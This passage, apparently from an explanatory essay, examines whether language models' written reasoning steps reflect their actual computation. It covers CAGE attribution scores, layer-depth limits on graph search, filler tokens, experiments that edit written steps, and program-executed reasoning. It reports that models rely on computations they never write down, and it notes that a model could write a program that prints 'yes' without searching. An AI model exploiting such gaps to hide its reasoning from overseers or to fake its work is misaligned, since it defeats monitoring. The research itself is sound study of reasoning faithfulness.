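Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct influence alone, using five attribution methods, two scoring measures, two models with 8 billion parameters and two datasets. One dataset required the model to combine facts from a long text, and the other to repeat facts from a list. CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, though some differences were negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better. It also scored better in all 40 comparisons on a set of mathematics questions, by 16%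 on average.

To score an explanation, they replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with those ranked most important, and recorded how quickly the original output became less probable. This assumes that removing important sentences makes the output less likely. The two-route graph shows how this assumption can fail in both directions. Removing 4→5 may not lower the probability of "yes", even if the model used the route through 5, because the route through 6 remains. But it would make the exact text "4→5→7" much less likely, even though the answer hadn't changed. Removing more sentences helps with the first problem because it eventually breaks both routes.

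The test's design also favours some explanations. Two of the five attribution methods measure influence by replacing sentences with the same markers the test uses, so they partly predict its result. Because CAGE discards negative scores, it can't identify an edge that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the method as an abstraction for following influence, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. The results support using CAGE, rather than scores that ignore the written steps, to choose which edges to test.

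### Searches too long for one forward pass

For a path of two edges, a model may be able to find the answer before it writes anything, so the written path may play no part in reaching it. The model can't always do this for long paths, because information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites theoretical work showing that this limit prevents a transformer from solving problems such as graph connectivity at every size. At the tree model's pace, 32 layers would cover only 31 edges, and the small model that learned path merging managed only 14 steps.

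The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. When it writes "9", that token re-enters at the first layer, so a result from the top of the network becomes available at the bottom. The next pass only has to find the edge that leaves node 9. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that attend to the latest written result to produce the next one.

They also report that models can solve some harder problems after writing only dots, and suggest that the extra tokens provide the depth the model needs. This can't fully explain a long search. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't let it do more steps that each depend on the one before. If a search needs more dependent steps than the layers allow, the tokens the model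 writes have to carry some of the intermediate results.

The written steps therefore probably matter more in long graph searches than in short ones. They may still be incomplete, because the model can search several edges ahead between two written steps or rule out a dead end without mentioning it. The swapped maze records show that the text also may not mean what it seems to mean. The maze models could still do part of the computation while writing the final path, one move at a time.

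An experimenter can test a written step by changing it. In the original four-edge graph, we could replace "4 leads to 5" with "4 leads to 6" and let the model continue. If it goes on to 8, it was using the written step to search. If it returns to 5 and 7 without comment, it had the information elsewhere. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Jin and Harrasse summarize a similar project that changed individual tokens. Many written steps influenced what followed, but the models also relied on computations they never wrote down.

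Writing out every step does not guarantee a correct search. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* tested models from 2024 and 2025 on chains of up to 1,536 steps, where each node leads to only one other. Accuracy still fell quickly as the chains grew longer, even though the models had not run out of space to write.

### When a program computes the answer

The link between text and answer is certain if a program computes the answer from what the model wrote. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) had a model write a list of numbers and operations, including which results each operation uses, and a program then carried out the operations. They tested this on school mathematics problems with redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that memorized answers would be wrong. Qwen3-4B got 44% right with this method but almost none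 when trained to give only the answer, so the executed steps must have computed something the model couldn't compute directly.

Requiring executable steps can also lower accuracy. On competition mathematics, the same model scored 30% with executable steps and 85% after reinforcement learning with free text, though it had probably seen some of those problems in training.

If the graph is given as an edge list, a model could write a program to search it. Rerunning the program with each edge deleted in turn would show which single deletions change the program's result. The model might still copy an edge wrongly into the program, write a program that prints "yes" without searching, or ignore the program's result in its final answer. A reader can find each of these errors in the text without looking inside the model.
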